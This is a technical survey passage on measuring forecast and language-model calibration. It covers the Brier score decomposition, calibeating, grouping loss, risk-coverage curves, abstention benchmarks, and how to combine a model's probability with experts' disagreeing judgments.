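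John von Neumann's minimax theorem completes the argument. In a finite game where players may randomize, if a player has a reply to each of the opponent's strategies that secures some result, that player also has a single strategy that secures it against all of them. The forecaster therefore doesn't need to know anything about the rainmaker. Hart also shows that *N*³ days are enough to bring the expected average gap between forecasts and frequencies down to 1/*N*, so 1,000 days are enough for a gap of ten percentage points and a million days for a gap of one.

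Hart's argument proves that such a strategy exists without describing it. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simple one. For each forecast on the grid, the forecaster tracks the number of rainy days that followed it minus the number expected. Suppose it rained on 11 of the 20 days with a 40% forecast, three more than expected, and on nine of the 20 days with a 50% forecast, one fewer than expected. Today the forecaster announces 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4, in inverse proportion to the sizes of the two errors. Rain would add to the surplus if the forecast is 40% but reduce the shortfall if it is 50%, and a dry day would do the opposite. With these probabilities, the two effects nearly cancel whether or not it rains, so the record hardly gets worse on average. The small remainder comes from the ten-point gap between the two forecasts,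 and a finer grid shrinks it.

The forecaster can always find a move like this. There can't be too few rainy days after forecasts of 0%, or too many after forecasts of 100%. So either some number on the grid has no error, and the forecaster announces it, or there are two neighboring numbers where the lower has had too many rainy days and the higher too few. The forecaster must choose between those two at random, because a rainmaker who could predict each forecast would make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%.

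This procedure, which Foster and Hart call "backcasting", uses no information about tomorrow's weather. They suggest that we shouldn't be surprised to find calibration often, because it is so easy to achieve. For instance, the website FiveThirtyEight gave a 10% chance in 107,962 forecasts, and the events happened 9% of the time. Foster and Hart do not claim that such forecasters hedge on purpose.

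Hedging requires learning each outcome before making the next forecast. A language model that answers a thousand questions in one batch cannot hedge, so good calibration is somewhat better evidence in its case. But the model could still be well calibrated if it gave its average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

Calibration is still useful because it lets people use forecasts without studying the forecaster's record. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old forecasting model was uncalibrated, so its buyers had learned to order more than the model suggested. When the company switched to a more accurate and calibrated model, it lost money until the buyers stopped ordering extra.

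### Calibeating and expertise

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) argue that expertise shows in the refinement error. They imagine a place where rain, once it starts, very likely lasts exactly two days. A forecaster who has noticed this gives one probability of rain for the day after a first rainy day and another for the day after a second. If the pattern holds 90% of the time, outcomes within each of those groups have a variance of only 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a coin toss. This variance doesn't depend on the probabilities the forecaster gives the two groups, so the forecaster's knowledge of the weather shows in how they sort the days.

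Replacing each forecast with how often the event happened when that forecast was given easily removes the calibration error in hindsight, and it leaves the refinement error unchanged. Foster and Hart prove that a user can get almost the same result while the forecasts are still coming in, by replacing each one with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run, the corrected forecasts beat the originals by at least the originals' calibration error, hence the name "calibeating". The overconfident model's 90% would move to 80%, and its Brier score would approach 0.16.

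The proof compares the running frequency, which the user knows, with the final frequency, which is not yet known. When a forecast appears for the *i*th time, using the running frequency instead of the final one adds at most 1/*i* to the total squared error. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows only logarithmically, so the average added error per day shrinks towards zero. With 11 possible forecasts (0%, 10% and so on), Foster and Hart's bound on this average is 0.087 after 1,000 days and 0.011 after 10,000. The guarantee holds for any sequence of weather and forecasts, even one chosen by an adversary.

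Poor refinement cannot be repaired in this way, because changing the numbers can merge groups but cannot separate claims that received the same number. A user with a long enough record should therefore prefer a miscalibrated model with low refinement error to a calibrated one that sorts claims badly.

The same reasoning applies when a model outscores experts. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark that compares AI forecasting agents with market prices, splits an agent's lead over the market into a gain in resolution and a gain in calibration. Uncertainty drops out because it is the same for both on the same claims. If the whole lead came from calibration, a user could get the same benefit by correcting the market's prices, without consulting the agent. A gain in resolution is a much better reason to consult it.

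Calibeating also works with several forecasters. The user looks up the past claims that received the same combination of forecasts and states the share that came true. In the long run, this does at least as well as correcting any one of the forecasters. The hospital planner would look up how often claims came true when the model gave 80% and the specialists gave 20%. But two forecasters with 11 possible forecasts each can produce 121 combinations, and the bound on how much learning all their frequencies can worsen the score falls to 0.015 only after 100,000 claims.

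### Grouping loss

Refinement error has two sources. Some claims are unpredictable from the information available, and others get the same stated probability although the information could have told them apart. Grouping loss is the error from this second source. Let a claim's true chance be its probability given everything in the model's input. Grouping loss is then the variance of the true chances among claims with the same stated probability, averaged over all the claims. This gives another three-part split:

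Brier score = calibration error + grouping loss + irreducible loss

*Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates grouping loss with a model that gives some patients a 60% risk of cancer. The model is calibrated on these patients if 60% of them have cancer, but they could be a mixture of patients who certainly have cancer and patients with a 20% risk. If the two groups are the same size, the refinement error of 0.24 consists of 0.16 in grouping loss and 0.08 in irreducible loss. The model's estimate would be 40 percentage points too low for half the patients and 40 points too high for the other half, and no calibration curve would show these errors. Claims that experts dispute could be a hidden subgroup of this kind.

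Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody observes true chances. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a way to estimate a lower bound for it. Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to each image in a set and is right about 70% of them. If some feature divides the set into equal halves with accuracies of 60% and 80%, the true chances must vary, and grouping loss within the set is at least 0.01. The chances may also vary within each half, so the true loss may be higher.

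In practice, their method has four steps:

1. Sort the predictions into bins by confidence.
2. Within each bin, use part of the data to train a decision tree that looks for regions with different accuracy. The tree works on the network's internal representation of each input.
3. Measure each region's accuracy on the rest of the data, and subtract the spread that chance alone would produce.
4. Subtract the spread that binning creates, because predictions at 71% and 79% should differ in accuracy even if they share a bin.

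Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied this to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet images, but most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object. Recalibration did not remove it. The recalibrated ConvNeXt Tiny network, for example, was still strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. The team also trained a language model, BART, to recognize five topics in questions from Yahoo Answers. They found no evidence of grouping loss on those topics but clear signs of it on five new ones. In both tests, grouping loss appeared mainly on material unlike the training data.

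Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, extended the method to models that write their own answers. They asked versions of LLaMA, Mistral and Mixtral about people's birth years, the founders of businesses and the composers of songs, with roughly 10,000 questions of each type. When they derived Mistral's confidence from the consistency of its repeated answers about birth years, the overall calibration curve was close to ideal. Calibration was also satisfactory when the questions were about American and French people, but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

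Calibration error exceeded the estimated grouping loss in all 17 combinations of model, method and question type before any correction, but grouping loss was larger in 13 of them after ordinary recalibration. In the most striking case, Mistral's stated confidence about composers, recalibration removed more than 99.9% of the calibration error but only about 4% of the grouping loss. Chen and colleagues then recalibrated eight automatically chosen subgroups separately, which removed about 91% of the original grouping loss and cut the remaining Brier score by a further 22%. Subgroup recalibration had no advantage on open-ended questions.

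These models are old by 2026 standards, and their figures may not hold for newer ones. *ConfidenceBench* covers more recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and shows that calibration still varies with the type of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and the exact wording of well-known books, but slightly underconfident on questions whose answers it could not have known. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types tested. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did not estimate grouping loss, which would require comparing types of question at the same stated confidence, but their results suggest where to look for it.

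### Measuring calibration error

Murphy's formula assumes that many claims share each stated probability. Models often produce values as specific as 71% or 72.5%, so analysts group nearby values into bins. The most common measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), is the average absolute gap between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. The Brier score's calibration error squares the gaps instead.

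The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose a model gives 60% confidence to 50 answers and gets 40 right, and gives 80% confidence to another 50 and gets 30 right. With a single bin from 50% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is zero. With ten bins, the two groups fall into separate bins, and the ECE is 20 percentage points.

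Wide bins can hide real errors, but narrow bins hold so few claims that chance can create apparent ones. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, chance alone produces an average gap between the forecast and the share of true claims of about ten points in a bin of ten independent claims at 80%, and about one point in a bin of 1,000. With one claim per bin, the refinement error is zero for every forecaster, however ignorant. Siegert notes that if the analyst replaces each forecast with its bin's average, Murphy's three parts no longer add up to the original score, although parts calculated as score differences still do.

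Researchers commonly report a binned error next to a proper score. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), for instance, pairs a ten-bin ECE with the Brier score. *CALIBER* (2026) adds a measure of whether right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. *ConfidenceBench* uses the Brier score as its main measure and adds a calibration curve that is smoothed rather than binned. The paper calls the model with the lowest Brier score the best calibrated, but under Murphy's split this need not be true.

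Another approach avoids bins by measuring how much recalibration lowers the score. The analyst fits a correction to part of the data and applies it to the rest. Berta and colleagues prove that with the best possible correction, the score falls by the calibration error, and what remains is the refinement error. In practice the analyst must choose a family of corrections, and too simple a family will miss some errors. Temperature scaling, a popular one-parameter method, moves probabilities either all towards 50% or all away from it. It would make no correction in the earlier example, where the model was underconfident in its "true" answers and overconfident in its "false" ones by the same amount, although the calibration error there is 0.01.

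In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) used this idea to compare dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. They ranked the methods by how much each improved the Brier score, because no direct estimate of calibration error is generally accepted. Methods that rely on bins did well on a 15-bin ECE but often made the forecasts worse overall. The experiments did not include language models.

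In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) complain that researchers regularly release new language models and benchmarks without checking whether the models' confidence scores are calibrated. The check needs only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong grade for each answer, and they note that most benchmarks already supply both.

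## Selective-prediction curves and tests of when language models should abstain

Under selective prediction, a user accepts only the answers for which the model's confidence passes a threshold, and refers the rest to a specialist or leaves them open. If the model is right more often when it is more confident, its error rate on the accepted answers will be lower than its overall error rate, sometimes much lower. The hospital planner might hear that the model is wrong on only 4% of the claims it is most confident about. Analysts usually read such a figure off a risk-coverage curve.

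### How to draw the curve

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, define its two axes. Coverage is the share of claims on which the user accepts the model's answer, and selective risk is the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. The analyst then proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the answers from most to least confident.
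2. Accept only the first answer and calculate the error rate among accepted answers.
3. Accept the next answer, recalculate, and continue until every answer is in.
4. Plot each error rate against its coverage.

Suppose a model gives five answers with confidences of 95%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, and the third and fifth are wrong. If we add the answers one at a time, from most to least confident, the error rates are 0%, 0%, 33%, 25% and 40%. The last is the model's ordinary error rate. The average of the five rates is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), here 0.197, and lower is better. When several answers share the same confidence, *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses the expected error rate for a random order, so that the result does not depend on the order in which the data was stored.

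A perfect ordering would put both wrong answers last and reduce the area to 0.13. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies the gap between a model's curve and this ideal, and proves that poor ranking is only one of several possible causes. Unpredictable outcomes, a model too limited for the task, small samples, and changes in the data can also widen the gap.

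### Ranking without calibration

The curve depends only on the order of the answers. Squaring every confidence in the example gives 90%, 81%, 64%, 49% and 36%, which leaves the order and the curve unchanged. But average confidence falls from 79% to 64%, much closer to the model's 60% accuracy, and the Brier score improves from 0.221 to 0.169. The curve therefore cannot show whether a model is calibrated. The squaring also affects a user who accepts every answer above 75%, who would accept three answers before it and two after.

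For the same reason, Rabanser and Papernot conclude that ordinary recalibration does little for selective prediction, since it rarely changes which answers rank highest.

The curve measures whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. In the example, five of the six pairs of right and wrong answers are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.83. A Brier or log score also rewards good ranking but, as Traub and colleagues object, mixes it with calibration. Resolution doesn't isolate ranking either, since a model that gave its most reliable answers the lowest confidence could have high resolution and a poor curve.

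### Flaws in the area under the curve

A wrong answer counts at the step where the analyst accepts it and at every later step. Among *N* answers, an error in position *r* adds (1/*r* + 1/(*r*+1) + … + 1/*N*)/*N* to the area. With 1,000 answers, an error in position 1 adds about eleven times as much as one in position 500.

This can reward the worse model. Suppose two models each answer ten questions:

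| | Positions of errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 9, 10 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.324 |
| Model B | 4, 5, 6, 10 | 60% | 0.63 | 0.269 |

Model A is more accurate and ranks its answers better, but model B has the better area under the curve. Traub and colleagues found a real case on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, where four confident errors out of 446 produced the worst peaks in the better method's curve. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so a model can incur the largest penalty for correctly contradicting a wrong label.

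Their alternative, the AUGRC, divides the accepted errors by the number of all answers instead of the number accepted so far. An error in first place then counts only about twice as much as one in the middle. For a large sample with accuracy *a*:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)²

The AUGRC always improves when accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same. In the small example, it is 0.13 for model A and 0.19 for model B. Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of measuring confidence on six datasets, and switching to the AUGRC changed the top three on five of them.

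The AUGRC has critics too. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that if two confidence measures apply to the same answers, *a* is fixed and the AUGRC ranks them exactly as the AUROC does, so it provides no independent check. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) keeps the older area because the AUGRC gives less weight to errors at low coverage. This lower weight matters to the planner, who would override specialists only on the model's surest claims. An analyst who knows roughly what coverage she will use should also report the error rate there. *ShiftGuard*, for instance, lists it at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

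### A 4% error rate and a 60% error rate

Neither area separates the claims that experts dispute from the rest. Suppose a model's 500 most confident claims include 20 errors, so the curve shows a 4% error rate. Specialists disagree with ten of these claims, and on those the planner has to choose between the model and the specialists. The model is wrong on six of the ten, or 60%, compared with 14 of the 490 claims the specialists agree with, or just under 3%.

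The curve doesn't show this because the dissents make up only 2% of the claims, so even if all ten were wrong, they would have added only two percentage points to the total error rate. If the claims are yes/no, the planner could follow the specialists on those ten and the model on the other 490, and make 18 errors instead of 20.

Anyone who offers a curve as grounds for overriding experts should therefore draw it using only the claims on which the model and the experts disagree. The analyst sorts these claims by the model's confidence and plots the model's error rate next to the experts'. On yes/no claims exactly one side is right, so the model does better than the experts only where its error rate is below 50%. With more than two options both sides can be wrong, so the analyst needs both curves. Ten claims are far too few to estimate either curve. If the ten were a random sample, six errors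 would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

Demanding higher confidence may not help on such a subset. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets in which a misleading cue often accompanies the right label. One task was to detect fluid around the lung from a chest X-ray. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to rely on the tube and then miss patients who have fluid but no tube, and who may still need a diagnosis.

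On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the classifiers abstained more. Accuracy on the worst group followed a different path:

- On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair color in photographs of celebrities, it fell.
- On three datasets, including the X-rays, it rose at some coverages and fell at others.
- On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% when coverage dropped to half, while accuracy on the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

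Jones and colleagues explain the pattern using each answer's margin. The margin equals the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus that confidence if it is wrong, with zero confidence meaning a coin toss. A stricter threshold discards answers with margins near zero and keeps the confident ones, both right and wrong. They prove that if the margins have a symmetric distribution of a suitable shape, such as a bell curve, raising the threshold increases accuracy for groups that start above 50% and decreases it for groups that start below. For example, a threshold of one standard deviation raises accuracy from 80% to 93% in one group but lowers it from 40% to 32% in another.

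The model in the earlier example was right on only 40% of its dissents. If its margins on contested claims followed a bell curve, the planner would do worse by waiting for a more confident dissent. Real margins may not follow a bell curve, which is another reason to draw the selective-prediction curve on contested claims.

Jones and colleagues also found that abstention helped every group when they trained classifiers to have similar accuracy across groups, but this training required knowing each example's group.

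### Confidence in current language models

Language models still differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. On the four-option questions of *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, while GPT-5 scored between 0.117 and 0.141 depending on how much reasoning it did. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Almost all its confidences were either near 25% or above 80%, whereas Opus 4.6 used the whole range and was right more often when it was more confident.

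Good calibration and good ranking do not always go together in these models. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) measures both for four of them. On one set of tasks, their stated confidence gave these results:

| Model | AUROC (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.748 | 0.159 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.712 | 0.316 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.670 | 0.075 |
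| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.391 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has by far the smallest calibration error, but its confidence is only third best at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. A user who takes stated confidence at face value would be better off with Claude. If the models were equally accurate, a user with enough past results to set a confidence threshold might prefer Gemini 3.5 Flash. On another set of tasks, one of the paper's methods cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's calibration error from 0.076 to 0.017 but raised its AUROC only from 0.809 to 0.822.

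Selecting answers by confidence works badly when a model is nearly certain of everything. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models how confident they were in answers they had researched as agents. In the simpler version of the test, GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more, averaging 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were right. In the version with buried evidence, a 90% cutoff would have removed five of 123 answers. Four of the five were wrong, but the error rate would have dropped only from 21% to 19%. Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more.

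### Tests of when models abstain

A model can also make the selection itself by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm reports a net score, the percentage of questions the model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, with abstentions counting as zero. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer whenever its confidence is above 50%, so the test measures abstention at only that threshold.

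Scores have risen quickly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page reports that at the launch in November 2025 the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. The page now lists GPT-6 Astra at 44 on the same scale. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, but Claude Fable 5.2 still reached 67. It got 79% of the questions right, so it must have got about 12% wrong, or roughly one in eight of the answers graded right or wrong.

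The site also reports a hallucination rate, the share of questions a model answers wrongly among all those it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest, at 4%. The rate is hard to interpret without the accuracy, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has the third lowest rate.

More capable models do not necessarily abstain more. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of the original questions right, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. This works out to about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per hundred questions, so the net score stayed the same. The two models are equally good for a user whose threshold is 50%, but a user who needs 90% certainty would prefer Fable 5, which abstained more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports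 the same pattern for Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards. On the public questions, it abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score of 0.57 was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether models can follow a user-set threshold. The scoring rule, proposed by Kalai and colleagues, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for an abstention, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a model that answers 80% of the questions and gets 60% of those right averages 0.63, while one that always abstains gets 0.75. Moon stated the rule in the prompt and put short factual questions to 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion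 parameters. When *t* was 0.75, all 12 scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

The prompt's wording affected abstention far more than the threshold did. Adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when *t* rose from 0.5 to 0.9, although a higher threshold should have made the models abstain more. Moon also told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked only whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037.

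Larger models seem to do better. Moon reports that the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as *t* rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

Users can instead apply the threshold themselves. Moon asked each small model whether its own answer was correct, recalibrated the resulting probability on questions with known answers, and accepted only answers above *t*. This guarantees that a higher threshold never lets more answers through. The method also beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 0.5. But when Moon recalibrated on one set of questions and applied the result to another, the method did worse than the instruction at a threshold of 0.75. A threshold tuned on ordinary questions could fail in the same way on claims that experts dispute.

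Abstention carries some information about errors. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), reasoning models first answered a question and later had the option to abstain. In all 16 combinations of model and dataset, they abstained more often when their first answer had been wrong. Their overall abstention rates ranged from 4% to 46%. Reasoning models may have more trouble abstaining when a question has no good answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models, now more than a year old, on 20 datasets that included questions with false premises and questions nobody can answer. They found that training models to reason made their abstention 24% worse on average.

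Tests of factual recall are also limited as evidence of how often a model is right when it disagrees with experts. Their answer keys mostly record what experts accept, so a model that contradicts the experts is marked wrong even if it is right. To measure this, researchers need claims that will be settled by something other than expert opinion, such as the result of a drug trial.

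## Whether average calibration carries over to disagreements with experts

Good average calibration does not, in general, carry over to disagreements with experts. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no claims with 80% confidence each and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. Experts agree with the model on 900 of the claims, and it is right on 765 of those, or 85%. They disagree with it on the other 100, and it is right on only 35 of them.

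Someone who knows that the experts disagree with one of these answers should therefore give it a 35% chance of being right and side with the experts. The model's Brier score is 0.16 over all the claims but 0.43 on the contested ones, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time.

The difference between the two groups is a case of grouping loss, because claims with different chances of being right all received the same 80%:

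0.9 × (0.85 − 0.80)² + 0.1 × (0.35 − 0.80)² = 0.0225

The contested claims are a tenth of the total and account for nine-tenths of this loss.

If a model is calibrated at 80%, 200 of 1,000 claims it makes with 80% confidence will be wrong, but calibration doesn't determine which ones. If experts disagree with 100 of the claims, the model could be wrong on all of them, none of them, or any number in between. Average calibration constrains the model's accuracy on the disagreements only when there are more than 200 of them. If experts disagreed with 400 claims, for example, the model would have to be right on at least 200.

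### What two overall accuracies imply

The experts' own accuracy narrows this down a good deal. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on a set of yes/no claims, *b* the experts' accuracy on the same claims, and *d* the share on which they disagree. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those claims add equally to *a* and *b*. Where they disagree, exactly one side is right. If the model wins a share *w* of the disagreements, then *a* − *b* = *dw* − *d*(1 − *w*), and so

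*w* = 1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/(2*d*)

In the example, the experts are right on 765 of the claims where they agree with the model and on 65 of the contested ones, or 83% overall. The formula puts the model's accuracy on contested claims at 0.5 − 0.03/0.20 = 0.35, which matches this count. The model is wrong in almost two-thirds of its disagreements with the experts, even though its overall accuracy is only three points lower than theirs.

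So the side that is more accurate overall is right in most of the disagreements, and the same lead gives it a larger share when disagreements are rarer. A side with a two-point lead is right in 60% of disagreements if the sides disagree on 10% of claims, and in 70% if they disagree on 5%. The hospital planner therefore has reason to favor a model that has outperformed the specialists on the same claims. But dividing by a small *d* magnifies any error in the measured lead. If the analyst took the two accuracies from different samples and the lead is off by two points, the model's share is off by ten points when *d* is 10%.

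The share *d* varies widely. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with the base models they were trained from. In the median pair, the two models chose different options on 28.9% of a set of medical exam questions and on 46.7% of a set of mathematics problems. These questions have more than two options, so both models can be wrong when they disagree. In that case, (*a* − *b*)/*d* gives only the share of disagreements in which one side is right minus the share in which the other is right.

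The formula describes the disagreements as a whole, so its result may not hold within a single topic. A model that wins 120 of 200 disagreements might win 90 of 100 about elections but only 30 of 100 about drug trials, where the planner would do better to follow the specialists. The win rate can also vary with confidence. The model might win 75 of the 100 disagreements on which it was less confident and only 45 of the 100 on which it was more confident. The formula holds within a topic or confidence level if the analyst measures *a*, *b* and *d* there. But an analyst who has both sides' answers and the outcomes can count who won, so the formula is mainly useful for interpreting published totals.

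### Two calibrated sources with independent errors

Counting wins doesn't say what probability to adopt when a model is 90% confident that a claim is true and experts are 80% confident that it is false. One simple case has an exact answer. Assume that, among claims with these two confidence levels, the model is right 90% of the time, the experts are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two combinations produce a disagreement:

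- The model is right and the experts are wrong: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- The model is wrong and the experts are right: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

Given that they disagree, the model is right with probability 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. For any confidences *p* and *q* in opposite answers, the first party is right with probability

*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*]

Dividing the model's odds of 9 to 1 by the experts' odds of 4 to 1 gives 9 to 4. In the planner's case, the two 80% figures cancel out, giving 50% as before.

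In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula for two versions of a language model. They point out that selecting disagreements makes good confidences look bad. If each version independently has an 80% chance of being right on every question, 80% is the ideal confidence for both, but each is right on only half of the questions that exactly one of them gets right.

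Whenever two confident parties disagree about yes/no claims, at least one of them must be overconfident on those claims, however well calibrated both are overall. Exactly one of them is right each time, so their accuracies on those claims add up to 100%, but their confidences add up to more than that (170% in the example).

Experts often give only a verdict, without a probability. For such cases, *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Kerrigan and others, which also assumes independence. The analyst multiplies the model's probability for each answer by how often the experts give their verdict when that answer is correct, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the experts reject 20% of true claims and 80% of false ones, their rejection lowers the model's 90% to 69%, as before. A rejection from stricter experts,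 who reject 40% of true claims and 95% of false ones, lowers it only to 79%, because it is weaker evidence. If the experts rejected every claim, the 90% would not change.

### How correlated errors change the result

A model that learned from the experts' own publications will probably share some of their mistakes. Take 1,000 claims on which the model is 90% confident in its answer and the experts are 80% confident in theirs, whether or not the answers agree, and let both accuracies match. The model then makes 100 errors and the experts make 200. The result depends on how many of these errors they share:

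| Claims both get wrong | Disagreements | Model right | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 200 | 67% |
| 20 (independent errors) | 260 | 180 | 69% |
| 50 | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 88 | 124 | 112 | 90% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

The more errors the two sides share, the larger the proportion of disagreements in which the more accurate side is right. Each additional shared error removes one disagreement in which the model would have been right and one in which the experts would have been right, so the model is still right in 100 more disagreements than the experts, but out of a smaller total. The model's 90% applies to the disagreements only if the two sides share about 88 errors, more than four times as many as expected by chance. If both sides were equally accurate, each would be right in half of the disagreements, however many errors they shared.

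In the opening example, the correlation between the model's errors and the experts' errors lowers the share of disagreements in which the model is right, because the experts are slightly more accurate. The model and the experts are both wrong on 135 claims, but would both be wrong on only 34 if their errors were independent. The model would then have been right in 45% of the disagreements instead of 35%.

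Nalisnick and colleagues prove that Kerrigan's method becomes less well calibrated as the model approaches the best possible use of its inputs, because the method's independence assumption then fails. When a person and such a model classify the same photograph, the model's probability already reflects almost everything the person can see, so the method counts that evidence twice. Their experiments with people's labels for photographs were consistent with this result.

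### No safe rule for combining calibrated numbers

The table assumes that the model is still right 90% of the time on claims about which the experts are 80% confident. Calibration alone doesn't ensure even that. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, warn that a calibrated forecast of 95% may be far from calibrated once the other party's forecast is known. An extreme case with 350 claims shows how:

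| Claims | Model's probability | Experts' probability | Number true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 90% | 90% | 270 |
| 30 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 30 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 20 | 40% | 40% | 20 |

Both parties are perfectly calibrated. Each gives a 90% probability to 300 claims, of which 270 are true, and a 40% probability to the other 50, of which 20 are true. But whenever they disagree, the party that gives 90% is wrong. Someone who always followed the more confident party would be right on 270 of the 350 claims, while someone who followed the same party throughout would be right on 300, whichever party they chose.

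Peng and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is unavoidable. Any fixed rule that turns the parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes/no verdict will be less accurate than the least accurate party in some situations, unless it always follows the same party. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident party all fail in this way.

The theorem's one exception is when a calibrated party states exactly 0% or 100%. That party is then right every time, so no further information can overturn its forecast. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest a division of labor where one party makes the decisions and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. Otherwise, a rule requires either independent forecasts, which the planner can't count on, or data on how both parties' forecasts and the outcomes vary together.

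### When the model's probability survives the experts' dissent

What those data would have to show can be stated exactly. Suppose the model gives a claim probability *p* and the experts give it probability *e*. The planner can adopt *p* without regard to *e* if

P(true | model says *p*, experts say *e*) = *p*

for every pair of *p* and *e* that occurs. In other words, the experts' view adds no information about the outcome to what the model's probability already contains.

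Of all the claims that a calibrated model puts at 80%, 80% must be true. If the share is higher among the claims where experts agree, it must therefore be lower among those where they disagree. In the opening example, experts agree on nine-tenths of the claims, and 85% of those are true, so only 35% of the remaining tenth can be true, which is 45 points below the model's figure.

The condition fails if the experts know something useful that isn't in the model's input, as a doctor who has treated a patient for years might. Once the experts' opinions are known, the model's probability is therefore least reliable in the cases where their extra knowledge is most useful.

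Assigning each claim to whichever party is more likely to judge it correctly doesn't avoid this problem. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the system assigning the claims must itself be calibrated finely enough to identify where each party is more accurate. This is impossible in general if the human relies on information the system cannot observe.

### Cross-calibration

In *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008), Feinberg and Stewart turned the condition into a test. At each step, every forecaster announces a range for the event's probability, such as 30–40%, without seeing the others' current announcements. The tester sorts the steps by the combination of ranges announced and calculates how often the event happened for each combination. A forecaster is cross-calibrated if, for every combination that keeps recurring, the frequency settles within the range that forecaster announced.

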